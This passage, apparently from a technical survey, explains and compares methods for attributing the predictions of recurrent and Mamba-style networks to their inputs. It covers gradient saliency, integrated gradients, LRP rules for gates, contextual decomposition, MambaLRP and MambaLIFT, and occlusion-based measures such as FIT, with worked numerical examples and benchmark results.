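
The result for early signals is weak evidence against gradients. The LSTM's accuracy was 53.4% with two classes, which is close to guessing, so it had hardly learned to use the signal, and a map that highlighted the early steps would have been wrong. Input-cell attention raised the accuracy to 100%, but it also changed the network, so the new map doesn't show which inputs the original LSTM used.

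The result for middle signals is stronger. The LSTM classified 98.6% of the sequences correctly, so it must have used the box, but the overlap was still 0.000.

A low overlap alone does not prove that importance faded with time, because the overlap measure depends on the size of the gradients as well as their pattern. It sums the smaller of |x| and the saliency score over all entries, then divides by the sum of the larger. Most of the data values are around 1 in size, so a map with exactly the right pattern but gradients of 0.001 would also score close to zero. The max-pooling network scores only 0.002 even when the signal is at the end, where little of the gradient can have vanished.

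Ismail and colleagues' second measure is more informative. It is a map's distance from a reference map with ones in the box and zeros elsewhere, scaled so that a blank map gets 1. As long as individual scores stay below 1, a distance above 1 means the gradients outside the box add up to more than those inside it. The LSTM's distance is 1.003 for middle signals. For late signals it is 0.985, so the gradients inside the box have the larger total.

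A follow-up, *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021), repeated the box experiment using only the ranking of the scores, which avoids the problem of scale. It measured precision (how many of the top-ranked entries are in the box) and recall (how much of the box they cover). Both rose as the signal moved later. On ten related synthetic datasets, ordinary LSTMs were 99% or 100% accurate, but their gradient maps had lower precision than a random ranking on every one.

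### Why an accurate network can have its largest gradients on noise

This can happen without any error in the gradient, even in a simple network with one hidden unit, h(t) = 0.9 h(t−1) + s(t), where s(t) is the sum of the 100 variables at step t. The network predicts the class from the sign of h(100). If the box covers all 100 variables, the expected accuracy is 51% for a signal in steps 1 to 30, 97% for steps 31 to 70, and 100% for steps 71 to 100. These figures are close to the LSTM's.

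The gradients of this network are the same for all three datasets. The last 30 steps account for 96% of their total and the middle 40 for 4%. So in the middle-signal data, almost all of the saliency falls on noise, even though the network gets nearly every sequence right. It succeeds because the many weak traces of the signal in the box add up, while the strong traces of late noise mostly cancel.

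The map still shows exactly how sensitive the network's output is to each input. A signal in the last steps would affect the output far more than an earlier one, but no signal ever occurs there in this dataset. An LSTM need not behave this way, because its gates vary with the input. But the example shows that a network can be highly accurate and its gradient correct even when saliency is highest at steps that contain no evidence. The error is in assuming that the evidence is where the sensitivity is highest.

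Ismail and colleagues tested a more realistic case with brain-imaging data. They trained networks to distinguish a gambling task from a memory task using the activity of 360 brain regions. Each sequence had 38 steps of the task followed by 10 steps of rest. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so the rest period contained no usable information about the task. Yet it supplied more than 70% of the top tenth of entries in the LSTM's saliency map, while making up 21% of the sequence.

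They then removed the top tenth of the entries. Accuracy fell by 2% for the LSTM and by 9.5% for the network with input-cell attention, but these figures come from two different networks. When they instead removed the entries ranked highest by the other network's map from the LSTM's input, the LSTM's accuracy fell by 6%. The LSTM therefore depended more on those entries than on the ones its own gradients ranked highest.

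Training also affects the bias. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo replace the entries with the smallest gradients with random values during training and penalise the network if its prediction changes, which teaches it to ignore those entries. In the box experiment, the LSTM then found the signal equally well at all three positions. The improvement did not carry over fully to the ten other datasets, where the average precision of the LSTM's plain gradient maps stayed about 0.12 below the random ranking, as after ordinary training.

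### Gradient times input

Multiplying each gradient by the value of its entry turns sensitivities into contributions relative to a baseline of zeros. In the forgetful network above, this helps when the contributions are averaged over many sequences of one class, because the noise then contributes zero and the box accounts for the whole mean output. In a single sequence, however, the noise in one of the last entries usually moves the output more than any one entry in the box, so a ranking of single entries would still put late noise first.

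For a linear model these scores satisfy completeness, but with gates they don't. Suppose the output is a stored value u = 4 multiplied by a gate v = 0.5, so it equals 2, and we treat both as inputs. The gradient is 0.5 for u and 4 for v, so each input gets a score of 2, and the scores add up to 4, twice the output. Each factor gets full credit for the product because its gradient is computed with the other factor held fixed.

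When the gradient is multiplied by the input, a negative input, which is common in time series, flips the sign of the score. The score needs this flip to measure the input's contribution. In the linear example from the first section, v(3) = −1 with a sensitivity of 2 lowers the output by 2, so its score is −2. *Right on Time* (2024) treats the flip as a defect and multiplies by the input's absolute value instead. Under that rule, v(3) would get +2, and the scores would add up to 4.5 instead of the output of 0.5.

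### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' integrated gradients replace the gradient at the input with its average along a path from the baseline. For an entry x(t,i) with baseline x′(t,i), the contribution is

IG(t,i) = (x(t,i) − x′(t,i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂x(t,i), evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′), dα

In practice, the integral becomes an average over a finite number of steps:

1. Choose a baseline sequence x′.
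2. Create a series of sequences that move in equal steps from x′ to the real sequence x.
3. Run the network on each and compute the gradient for every entry.
4. Average the gradients and multiply them by x − x′.

Averaging the gradients solves the problem of flat regions. For the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) from the first section, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, so the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole output.

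It also restores completeness for the gated product. When u and v grow from zero together, each gets a contribution of 1, for a total of 2. Because the split is equal, a value held in memory and multiplied by 50 such gates in turn would get only 1/51 of the output, and the gates would get the rest. Real LSTM gates are usually partly open at a baseline of zeros, which makes the split less extreme.

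Each step requires a full pass forward and backward through the sequence. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the contributions within 5% of the correct total. For an LSTM translation system they needed 100 to 1,000 steps, because the network was so nonlinear. They recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is too far from the correct total. In the translation of "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, the method attributed "morgen" mostly to "morning".

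They advise choosing a baseline that contains no signal and gives a network output near zero. For the translation system, they set all word vectors to zero but kept the markers for the start and end of the sentence. In a standardised time series, zero is the variable's mean, so with a baseline of zero an average reading gets no credit.

Other paths between the same two endpoints also satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry. If swapping two inputs never changes the output, and the two have equal values and equal baselines, they should get equal contributions. They prove that only the straight line guarantees this for every function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives other sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. The symmetry argument is weaker for sequences because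 the condition rarely applies to two time steps. In a recurrent network, swapping the readings at hours 5 and 20 nearly always changes the output.

### Paths made for sequences

With a baseline of zeros, every sequence on the path is a scaled-down copy of the original. *TIMING* objects that these copies may be unlike anything in the training data and that they all have the same shape. If a heart rate doubles between two hours, it doubles in every copy, so the method never measures how the network responds when that relation changes.

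The remedy is to scale down only part of the sequence at a time. A mask M has a 1 for each entry that starts at zero and a 0 for each entry that keeps its real value. The path then consists of the sequences

α (M ⊙ x) + (1 − M) ⊙ x, for α from 0 to 1

TIMING scores each entry by averaging its integrated gradient over random masks that include it. A simple version of the method masks each entry independently. TIMING instead draws random segments of consecutive steps, by default 50 segments of 10 to 48 steps, so that stretches of the series stay intact. To save time, it draws a new mask at each point of a single path instead of computing a whole path for every mask.

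The masks break completeness, so the scores need not add up to the change in the output. Take the product of u = 4 and v = 0.5, and suppose the masks include each input with probability one half. When the mask includes both, u gets 1, as with ordinary integrated gradients. When it includes only u, v stays at 0.5 and u gets 2. Averaged over the masks that include it, each input gets 1.5, so the scores add up to 3 for an output of 2. If the masks hardly ever included a second input, each score would be close to the change in the output when that input alone goes to zero. The method thus lies between integrated gradients and removing inputs one by one.

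The size of TIMING's improvement depends on the data. The paper tests mainly on a single-layer GRU and adds up how far the prediction moves as the top-scored entries are removed one after another. For predicting deaths in intensive care, ordinary integrated gradients score 0.342, independent masks up to 0.354 and TIMING 0.366, each with a standard error of about 0.02. When the removed entries are filled with averages instead of zeros, the gap shrinks, with integrated gradients at 0.172 and TIMING at 0.177. On data from a boiler, TIMING more than doubles the score, from 0.752 to 1.578.

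*Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWING, a method that explains the difference between two predictions made from moving windows of recent data. If a patient's estimated risk of sepsis rises from 10% to 90% and then falls to 70%, a map for the last estimate shows why the risk is high, but the doctor may want to know why it fell. SWING also changes the path, which starts at the window one step before a prediction and runs in straight segments through the windows that the network received. It averages over paths from the two starting windows, so the contributions add up exactly to the change in the prediction.

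On an LSTM that predicts when intensive-care patients will deteriorate, removing the 50 entries that SWING scored highest altered the change in prediction being explained 1.8 times as much as removing the top 50 from integrated gradients, and 1.6 times as much as removing the top 50 from TIMING. Removing the 50 entries that SWING scored lowest altered it about half as much as removing the bottom 50 from integrated gradients. However, the test suits SWING because Kim and colleagues filled each removed entry with the previous reading, and SWING's path also replaces readings with their neighbours in time. A reading that equals the one before it therefore counts for little in both the test and SWING's scores. Kim and colleagues did find that filling with zeros or averages produced much less realistic sequences, which supports their choice.

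### How context changes the gradient

The input Jacobian at one step depends on the hidden state, so earlier inputs can change how the network responds to later ones. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied this in a GRU trained to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews. Earlier work had found that such networks keep a running total of sentiment as a position along a line of hidden states. "Awesome" and "awful" move the state in opposite directions along this line, and without further input it stays almost where it is.

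Words such as "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line, to places where the input Jacobian is different. To measure the effect on a later word x, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo compute

barcode(x) = wᵀ ΔJ x

ΔJ is the input Jacobian after the modifier minus the input Jacobian on the line, and w contains the weights that turn the hidden state into the prediction. The modifier's barcode is the set of results for 100 positive and 100 negative words. For "the", the values are close to zero. "Extremely" makes positive words more positive and negative words more negative, while "not" shifts them in the opposite directions.

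A search through the 10,000 most common words for large changes in the Jacobian also turned up "never", "definitely" and, less obviously, "two" and "poisoning". Two directions of the hidden state accounted for 96.2% of the variation among the modifiers' effects. The effects faded with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. When the researchers removed these two directions from the hidden state at every step, the network stopped handling modifiers properly but still added up sentiment.

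Such effects are hard to divide between words. Suppose a network outputs +1 for "good" and −1 for "not good" by computing g(1 − 2m), where g = 1 if "good" is present and m = 1 if "not" comes before it. For "not good", gradient times input assigns −1 to "good" and −2 to "not", for a total of −3. Integrated gradients assign 0 to "good" and −1 to "not", which add up to the correct −1. But the zero for "good" is the average of a positive effect early on the path and a negative one later, and a reader could easily think the network ignored the word.

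An LSTM and another gated network handled modifiers much as the GRU did, but a plain recurrent network hardly changed its response to "awesome" after "not". Shuffling the words of each review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4 percentage points but had little effect on the plain network's.

The same GRU also shows that early inputs need not fade. Its recurrent Jacobians shrink a change along the line of stored sentiment very little. A word's effect on the prediction declines over about 50 words and then settles at a steady value, so the last words of a review get extra weight, but the earlier ones still count. The first words also get extra weight, because the network's initial state intensifies them as the word "extremely" would. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the part of the initial state that has this effect, the network misclassified 68 more test reviews.

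## Can the output be passed back through the gates and divided among the inputs?

In a gated network, the scores from gradient times input can add up to more than the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015, avoids this by dividing up the output. It gives the output a "relevance" equal to its value, then works backwards through the network, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it. If the shares at every step add up to the relevance being divided, the scores of the input entries add up to the output.

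### Dividing a sum

In *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, Hao (2020) explains the principle with a person whose two jobs pay 30,000 and 10,000 before tax, leaving 32,000 after tax. The natural way to attribute the 32,000 is in the same proportions, with 24,000 from the first job and 8,000 from the second. In a network, the pay before tax corresponds to a unit's weighted inputs, and the tax corresponds to its activation function.

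For a unit with the weighted sum z_j = Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j, this gives the epsilon rule:

R_i = Σ_j [a_i w_ij / (z_j + ε sign(z_j))] × R_j

The small number ε keeps the denominator away from zero when positive and negative terms nearly cancel, but a little relevance is lost to it. The bias b_j also receives a share, which is not passed back any further because a bias has no inputs. The scores therefore add up to the output minus the relevance lost to ε and the biases.

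LRP passes relevance through an activation function unchanged, whereas gradient times input multiplies by the function's slope. If a single input of 2 goes through tanh, the output is 0.96 and the slope is 0.07. Gradient times input therefore gives the input a score of 0.14, while LRP gives it the full 0.96.

The same rule carries relevance back through one step of an LSTM, if the gates count as fixed multipliers:

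1. Divide the output's relevance among the components of h(T) with the epsilon rule.
2. Pass it unchanged from h(T) to the memory cell c(T), treating the output gate and tanh together as an activation function.
3. Divide it between the two terms of the memory cell, the retained content f(T) ⊙ c(T−1) and the new content i(T) ⊙ z(T).
4. Divide the new content's share between x(T) and h(T−1), in proportion to their terms in the weighted sum inside z(T).
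5. Add up what c(T−1) has received directly and through h(T−1), and repeat for the step before.

Suppose the new contents at three steps are 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2, and the forget gate is always 0.5. The memory cell then holds 0.8, then 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, then 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If the output is this last value, step 3 gets −0.2 and the retained content gets 0.4. Half of the retained content came from each earlier step, so steps 1 and 2 get 0.2 each. These shares are the terms of the unrolled memory cell. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, by Arras and colleagues, derives the general form: if the connections from earlier hidden states to the cell input are left out, a step's relevance is proportional to its new content times the product of all later forget gates.

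### Dividing a product

A gate is not really fixed, since it depends on the inputs too. The question is how much of the relevance of gate × signal should go to the gate g and how much to the signal s. Researchers have used four rules, shown here with their shares for a gate of 0.6 and a signal of −0.5:

| Rule | Gate's share | Signal's share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
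| Proportional | g / (g + s) | s / (g + s) | 6 and −5 |
| Absolute | abs(g) / (abs(g) + abs(s)) | abs(s) / (abs(g) + abs(s)) | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| Half each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The proportional rule copies the rule for sums, but g and s are multiplied, so their sum has no meaning here. When a negative signal is about as large as the gate, the sum is close to zero and the shares become very large. With a gate of 0.6, a signal of −0.59 would give shares of 60 and −59. A larger ε makes the shares smaller but loses some of the relevance. In their sentiment experiments, Arras and colleagues needed an ε of 0.2 for this rule, against 0.001 elsewhere. With the same gate and a signal of −0.5, an ε of 0.2 shrinks the shares to 2 and −1.67, and two thirds of the relevance disappears.

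Relevance cannot explode under the absolute rule, but the rule still compares the gate with the signal, and the two have no common scale. A fully open gate that lets through a signal of 0.1 receives 91% of the relevance, even if it is open for every input. Splitting the relevance in half causes a different problem in a recurrent network. Each forget gate receives half of the remaining relevance, so a value that the cell has held for ten steps is left with less than 0.1% of the original amount.

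Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed giving everything to the signal. Their intuition is that the gate has already done its work in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so little relevance reaches it from above in the first place. Holding the gate constant has the same effect, because the product is then linear in the signal. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* adds a more formal argument, which models the relevance of the product as

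R = σ(z_g) × tanh(z_s) × constant

where z_g and z_s are the weighted sums that feed the gate and the signal. A Taylor expansion approximates this function from a nearby point where it is zero, and each variable's first-order term becomes its share. A sigmoid is never exactly zero, so R can only vanish where z_s = 0, and the nearest such point has the same z_g as the actual input. The gate has not changed between the two points, so its term is zero.

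The signal's term is σ(z_g) × z_s × constant, which only approximates R. At z_s = 1.5 it is about 1.7 times too large, because tanh has begun to flatten. The match is exact only if the identity or a ReLU replaces tanh. More importantly, the choice of expansion point assumes the conclusion, because it treats the gate as already set and so measures what the signal adds without accounting for what set the gate.

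Suppose the memory cell holds 4, all of it from an input u. The forget gate defaults to 0.5, but a later input v raises it to 0.9, so the output is 3.6. The signal-takes-all rule assigns 3.6 to u and nothing to v, although the output would have been 2 without v.

Arras and colleagues encountered this in a simple game where an agent is rewarded only for coins it collects after finding a moneybag. An LSTM learned to predict the total reward by opening its input gate once the agent had the moneybag. The signal-takes-all rule gave the moneybag no relevance, while the proportional and half-each rules gave it some. This network had no forget or output gates and its cell inputs were always positive, so the proportional rule's relevance scores could not explode.

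They also suggest changing the network to suit the method. In one variant, the forget gate is always 1, the cell input is positive, and external inputs reach the memory only through the cell input, while the gates receive only the outputs of other memory cells. This keeps relevance from fading or canceling in the memory cell, but the network may need more memory cells to solve the same task. The variant also doesn't settle how to credit an input that acts on a gate indirectly, as the moneybag example shows.

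### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, work forwards instead. They choose a word or phrase and split every state of the LSTM into two parts, h(t) = β(t) + γ(t), where β(t) is due to the phrase alone and γ(t) is everything that involves other inputs. The phrase's score is the part of the output that comes from the last β.

One method carries the split through an activation function by writing the function's result as a sum with one term for each part of its argument. Each term is the change in the result when that part is added, averaged over all orders of adding the parts, as for a Shapley value. For tanh(1 + 2) = 0.995, the 1 gets 0.40 and the 2 gets 0.60. The epsilon rule would divide the result in the ratio of 1 to 2, giving 0.33 and 0.66.

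Each gate and each stored value is now a sum, so multiplying them produces cross-terms. Products of a phrase part with another phrase part or with a bias go to β, and any product that involves an input outside the phrase goes to γ. In the example above, u alone scores 0.5 × 4 = 2, from the gate's default value, and v alone scores 0. The remaining 1.6 comes from the interaction between u and v, so it is assigned to neither. If u and v are scored together as a phrase, they get the full 3.6. The method can therefore show an interaction that the signal-takes-all rule credits entirely to u, but because the scores of single words leave out interactions, they do not generally add up to the output.

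Murdoch and colleagues do not split the output gate, because doing so did not improve results in their tests. An input that acts only by opening that gate therefore gets no credit. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that the decomposition is an approximation, and that dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions introduces further error.

The method's strength is in handling phrases that combine positive and negative parts. In "used to be my favorite", it scores "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while four other methods, including integrated gradients, score "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues also compared the scores of single words with the coefficients of a logistic regression. The regression ignores word order, so agreement with it is weak support for a method meant to explain the effects of context.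 On movie reviews the correlation was 0.76, against 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for the others. On Yelp reviews it was 0.52, within the other methods' range of 0.34 to 0.56.

### Addition and subtraction

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, devised a test where the correct scores are known. Each time step has two input variables, one of which is zero. The non-zero number is in the first variable at two steps, a and b, and in the second variable at all other steps. The network must add the two numbers in the first variable, n_a + n_b, or subtract them, n_a − n_b. A good attribution should give step a a score proportional to n_a, step b a score proportional to n_b for addition or −n_b for subtraction, and all other steps zero.

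They trained 50 LSTMs for each task, each with a single memory cell and 17 parameters. The networks learned from sequences of 4 to 10 steps, and the test used 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. All 100 networks solved their task almost perfectly, with a mean squared error below 0.0001, so errors in the scores are unlikely to come from the networks. The table shows the correlations of the scores with n_a and n_b, and the share of relevance that went to the two correct steps, averaged over the 50 networks for each task.

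| Method | Addition: correlations | Addition: share | Subtraction: correlations | Subtraction: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00 and 1.00 | 100% | 0.98 and −0.99 | 98% |
| Occlusion | 1.00 and 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 and −0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00 and 1.00 | 100% | −0.26 and −0.50 | 49% |
| LRP, signal takes all | 1.00 and 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 and −0.99 | 99% |
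| LRP, proportional | 0.01 and 0.10 | 18% | 0.03 and −0.08 | 15% |
| LRP, absolute | 0.07 and 0.12 | 18% | 0.01 and −0.23 | 15% |
| LRP, half each | 0.29 and 0.51 | 54% | 0.08 and −0.29 | 42% |

The three rules that give relevance to the gates fail even at addition. Spreading relevance evenly would give two steps out of 13 or 14 about 15% of it, and the proportional and absolute rules do hardly better. The half-each rule does better for n_b than for n_a, as one would expect if every forget gate on the way back receives half of the relevance.

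On subtraction, only gradient times input and the signal-takes-all rule pass. Unlike addition, subtraction depends on order, so the network has to use its gates to keep track of which number came first. Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion, which sets an input to zero and measures the change in the output, fails because the network was never trained on sequences with only one relevant number. The training data also had no all-zero steps, which may be why three quarters of the relevance landed on irrelevant steps. The researchers suspect that contextual decomposition fails because the gates are saturated, which makes splitting their values into separate terms inaccurate. The method's results also varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 0.39 for the correlation with n_a.

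Saturated gates would also explain why gradient times input does so well. The slope of a saturated gate is close to zero, so the method passes hardly any credit through it, much like the signal-takes-all rule.

The test favours methods that ignore gates. Arras and colleagues designed the sequences so that only the two numbers should get credit, and in these small networks the numbers enter through the cell input. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* reports that the signal-takes-all rule does worse when the LSTM has more memory cells, probably because the gates then also carry the values. The same can happen when the network adds only positive numbers. Arras and colleagues rightly regard the test as a minimum requirement, because failing with one memory cell is strong evidence against a method, but passing is little evidence of how it would do on larger networks.

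### Sentiment and grammar

The second experiment used a bidirectional LSTM that sorts movie reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with an accuracy of 46.3%. Arras and colleagues took the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words. From those the network classified correctly, they removed up to three words in decreasing order of relevance and measured the loss of accuracy. On their scale, random removal scores 0 and removal by occlusion scores 100. Occlusion is the standard because it measures nearly the same thing as the test.

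The signal-takes-all rule scored 97, contextual decomposition 92, gradient times input 66 and the plain gradient 35. The proportional rule scored 15, and the absolute and half-each rules did no better than random removal. A second test used inputs the network had misclassified and removed the lowest-scoring words first, to see whether accuracy would rise. The signal-takes-all rule scored only 49, contextual decomposition 36 and gradient times input 31, so words that count against a class are evidently harder to find.

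Contextual decomposition does well on sentiment after failing at subtraction, while gradient times input does the opposite. Sentiment depends much less on order than subtraction does, as the GRU's results on shuffled reviews showed. The two tests therefore measure different abilities, and only the signal-takes-all rule does well on both.

It also gives plausible scores to negation. In phrases like "not good" that the network classified as negative, the negation's relevance for the negative class averaged 2.5 and the positive word's averaged −1.4. "Good" thus still counts as evidence for a positive review, whereas integrated gradients gave it zero in the previous section's simple negation example.

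Hao's results show that single scores can be hard to interpret even when the network is right. A language model had to choose between verb forms such as "laugh" and "laughs". Hao started the propagation from the difference between the two forms' scores, so that relevance would explain the choice rather than the score of one verb alone. In sentences like "The senators laugh", the network always chose correctly, but the noun had the larger relevance in only 65% of cases. In the rest, the larger relevance went to "The", which carries no information about number. Across all sentence types, the relevance of nouns and that of their articles had a correlation of −0.73, so the article usually cancelled part of the noun's score. The sum for "The senators" is easier to interpret than either word's score.

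### Mamba and other recent models

In Mamba, h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t) x(t) and y(t) = C(t) h(t), where the coefficients A, B and C depend on the input. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, started from gradient times input and looked for the steps where the total is not conserved. They found three:

- **The activation function.** Mamba uses SiLU, which multiplies x by σ(x). The gradient counts x once as the signal and again through the sigmoid. Holding σ(x) constant restores the total.
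- **The coefficients of the update.** The gradient also flows through A, B and C, which adds relevance that was not in the output. Holding them constant turns each step into an ordinary linear update.
- **The output gate.** Each Mamba block multiplies the result of the recurrence by a gate computed from the same input. Gradient times input counts the product twice, so the method gives half the relevance to each factor.

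After these changes, one forward and one backward pass produce the scores about as fast as plain gradient times input. The remaining gap comes from biases.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues evaluated the relevance scores by removing inputs, once from most to least relevant and once from least to most, and measuring the area between the two output curves. A larger area is better. For a 130-million-parameter model that classifies movie reviews, the area was 1.98 for MambaLRP, 0.86 for integrated gradients and 0.08 for gradient times input. For a vision model, the areas were 4.72, 1.22 and −0.02. The comparison may be unfair to integrated gradients, which used only 30 steps along the path, which was too few for the LSTM translation system in the previous section.

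The repair for the coefficients matters most. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues let relevance flow through the coefficients again, the score fell from 1.98 to 0.58 on text and from 4.72 to 0.14 on images. Leaving out only the repair for the output gate lowered the score to 1.72 on text and 4.02 on images, and leaving out only the one for SiLU made little difference.

At a Mamba block's output gate, splitting the relevance in half beat the signal-takes-all rule, by 1.98 to 1.58 on text and 4.72 to 3.59 on images. Splitting in half failed badly in the LSTM results, but this gate acts outside the recurrence, so its relevance is halved once per block rather than at every time step. Inside the recurrence, MambaLRP holds the coefficients constant, which is the signal-takes-all rule. Both sets of results indicate that relevance should not leak into the gates at every time step.

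MambaLRP can show that a model reached a correct answer for the wrong reason. In one test, a model had to retrieve a passkey hidden in a long text, and it correctly produced the second part of the passkey, 300. The relevance scores attributed this output to the phrase "Pass the key to room 6300" instead of the passkey.

The same choice arises in other architectures. In transformers, *Playing the network backward* (2026) distinguishes rules that hold the attention weights fixed from AttnLRP, which also sends relevance through the computation of those weights. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) treats each LSTM cell as a small three-layer network and uses adjustable coefficients to divide relevance between its inputs. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) define rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix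 multiplication, so a new architecture needs no code of its own. These rules covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 architectures, including Mamba. However, coverage only means that relevance can pass through a model, and their main accuracy tests used image classifiers and transformers.

### Giving the gates credit again

Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, return to the credit that MambaLRP withholds from the coefficients. Their method explains the difference between the output and the output at a reference input, as integrated gradients do. For a product a × b that starts at a₀ × b₀, the rule is

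R_a = b₀ Δa + ½ Δa Δb and R_b = a₀ Δb + ½ Δa Δb

where Δ is the change from the reference. Each factor gets the effect of its own change and half of the joint effect. In the example with u and v, the stored value rises from 0 to 4 and the gate from 0.5 to 0.9. The stored value gets 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 and the gate gets 0.8, which add up to 3.6. Contextual decomposition leaves the interaction of 1.6 unassigned, and this rule divides it equally. For the product of three factors that writes new content into the state, the joint effect of all three is divided into thirds.

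MambaLIFT and MambaLRP were compared on two sizes of VMamba, a vision model that reads an image as four sequences running in different directions. When pixels were replaced with the mean colour, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 against 3.88 for MambaLRP on the smaller model, and 3.81 against 3.72 on the larger. Its advantage nearly disappeared when they were replaced with a blurred version of the image. Crediting the coefficients therefore improved the score slightly at most. With four references, MambaLIFT took at least 3 seconds to explain each image, while MambaLRP took less than 0.1.

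MambaLIFT conserves the total almost to the limit of numerical precision, so it is a good test of how much conservation achieves. Kakati and Puhan replaced the equal division of joint effects with one that gives them to whichever factor changes last. The total stayed exact, but the rank correlation with the original map fell to between 0.83 and 0.85. Using only the reference value of the coefficient that carries the state forward lowered it to 0.54. Changing the reference from the mean colour to black reduced the correlation to 0.11.

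The relevance of an internal mechanism was almost uncorrelated with the effect of switching it back to its reference value. The correlation was −0.09 for the input-dependent coefficients and −0.11 for the memory carried between steps. Over the whole network, memory accounted for 30% of the difference from the reference. But stopping the recurrence from carrying differences forward raised the output for the predicted class by 29% of that difference instead of lowering it.

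## What changes when an input is removed, and what should replace it?

One can measure an input's influence by changing it, running the network again and comparing the outputs. Occlusion changes one input entry or a short stretch of entries, and ablation changes a larger group, such as a variable's whole history. Permutation replaces values with ones from other sequences, or shuffles the values within one sequence, and averages the effect over many draws. These methods don't need gradients or propagation rules to trace influence through the network's internals, so they work for any model.

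Removing an input from a recurrent network means replacing it, because the network needs a number for every variable at every step. The score depends on the replacement, which can even determine whether the input counts for or against the output. In the linear network from the first section, u was (4, 1, 0), and u(2) had a sensitivity of 0.5. Setting u(2) to zero lowers the output by 0.5. Setting it to the mean of the three values, 1.67, raises the output by 0.33, and repeating the previous value, 4, raises it by 1.5.

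### Choosing a replacement

In a nonlinear network, a replacement value can also produce hidden states that never occurred in training. Because each hidden state depends on the one before it, that single value can affect every later step.

| Replacement | What the network receives | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | the dataset average if the data are standardised, otherwise often an impossible reading | a sudden jump and return, which may itself trigger a response |
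| Mean of the sequence | a typical value for this patient or machine | keeps most of the information if the variable changes little |
| Last value carried forward | a flat stretch | hides the latest change but keeps the level |
| Blurred series | an average of neighbouring values | keeps slow trends and flattens regular spikes |
| Random value from the training data | a value that is realistic by itself | may not fit the values around it |
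| Draw from a generative model | a value that fits the earlier readings | is only as good as the generative model |

The last two rows are examples of marginal and conditional replacement, and researchers disagree about which is right.

In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2020) tested occlusion on synthetic "Spike" data, replacing inputs with either uniform random noise or values from the training data. Each sequence has three variables with random spikes, and the label changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one of them, so the correct explanation is that single entry. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.89 with noise and 0.93 with training values. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*. Noise scored only 0.19, with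 large differences between runs, while training values scored 0.94. The series also contain trends, so a value that is normal early on may be far out of range later.

Even with a good replacement, removing a single reading may have little effect because its neighbours contain nearly the same information. Shapley values account for this redundancy by averaging each input's effect over many subsets of the other inputs.

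### FIT: explaining a shift in the prediction

Tonekaboni and colleagues' own method, Feature Importance in Time (FIT), is for networks that make a prediction at every step. It measures how much of the latest shift in the prediction a set S of new readings explains. Ordinary occlusion removes the readings of interest, whereas FIT keeps them and removes all the other readings at that step:

1. Train a generative model to predict the distribution of the next step's readings from all earlier ones. FIT uses a Gaussian distribution that includes the correlations between variables.
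2. Keep the readings in S at step t, and draw the others from this distribution, given the readings in S.
3. Run the network on several such draws and average its predictions.
4. Compare this average with the actual prediction at step t, and compare the actual prediction with the one at step t−1.

The comparisons use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)), which is zero when the two distributions are the same. Writing X(1…t) for all readings up to step t, the score is

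I(S, t) = KL(p(y | X(1…t)) ‖ p(y | X(1…t−1))) − KL(p(y | X(1…t)) ‖ p(y | X(1…t−1), x_S(t)))

The first term measures the whole shift in the prediction, and the second measures the part that S leaves unexplained. Suppose a patient's estimated risk of death rises from 10% to 50%, which makes the first term 0.51. If the new heart rate alone gives an average prediction of 40%, the second term is 0.02 and the heart rate scores 0.49, nearly the whole shift. If the new blood pressure alone gives 5%, the second term is 0.83 and the blood pressure scores −0.32, because it lowers the predicted risk when the full set of new inputs raises it.

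The FIT formula can give variables credit for a shift that none of them caused. Suppose a network's risk estimate rises every hour, whatever the readings are. The first term is then positive, and the second is zero for every variable because no replacement makes a difference, so every variable gets full credit.

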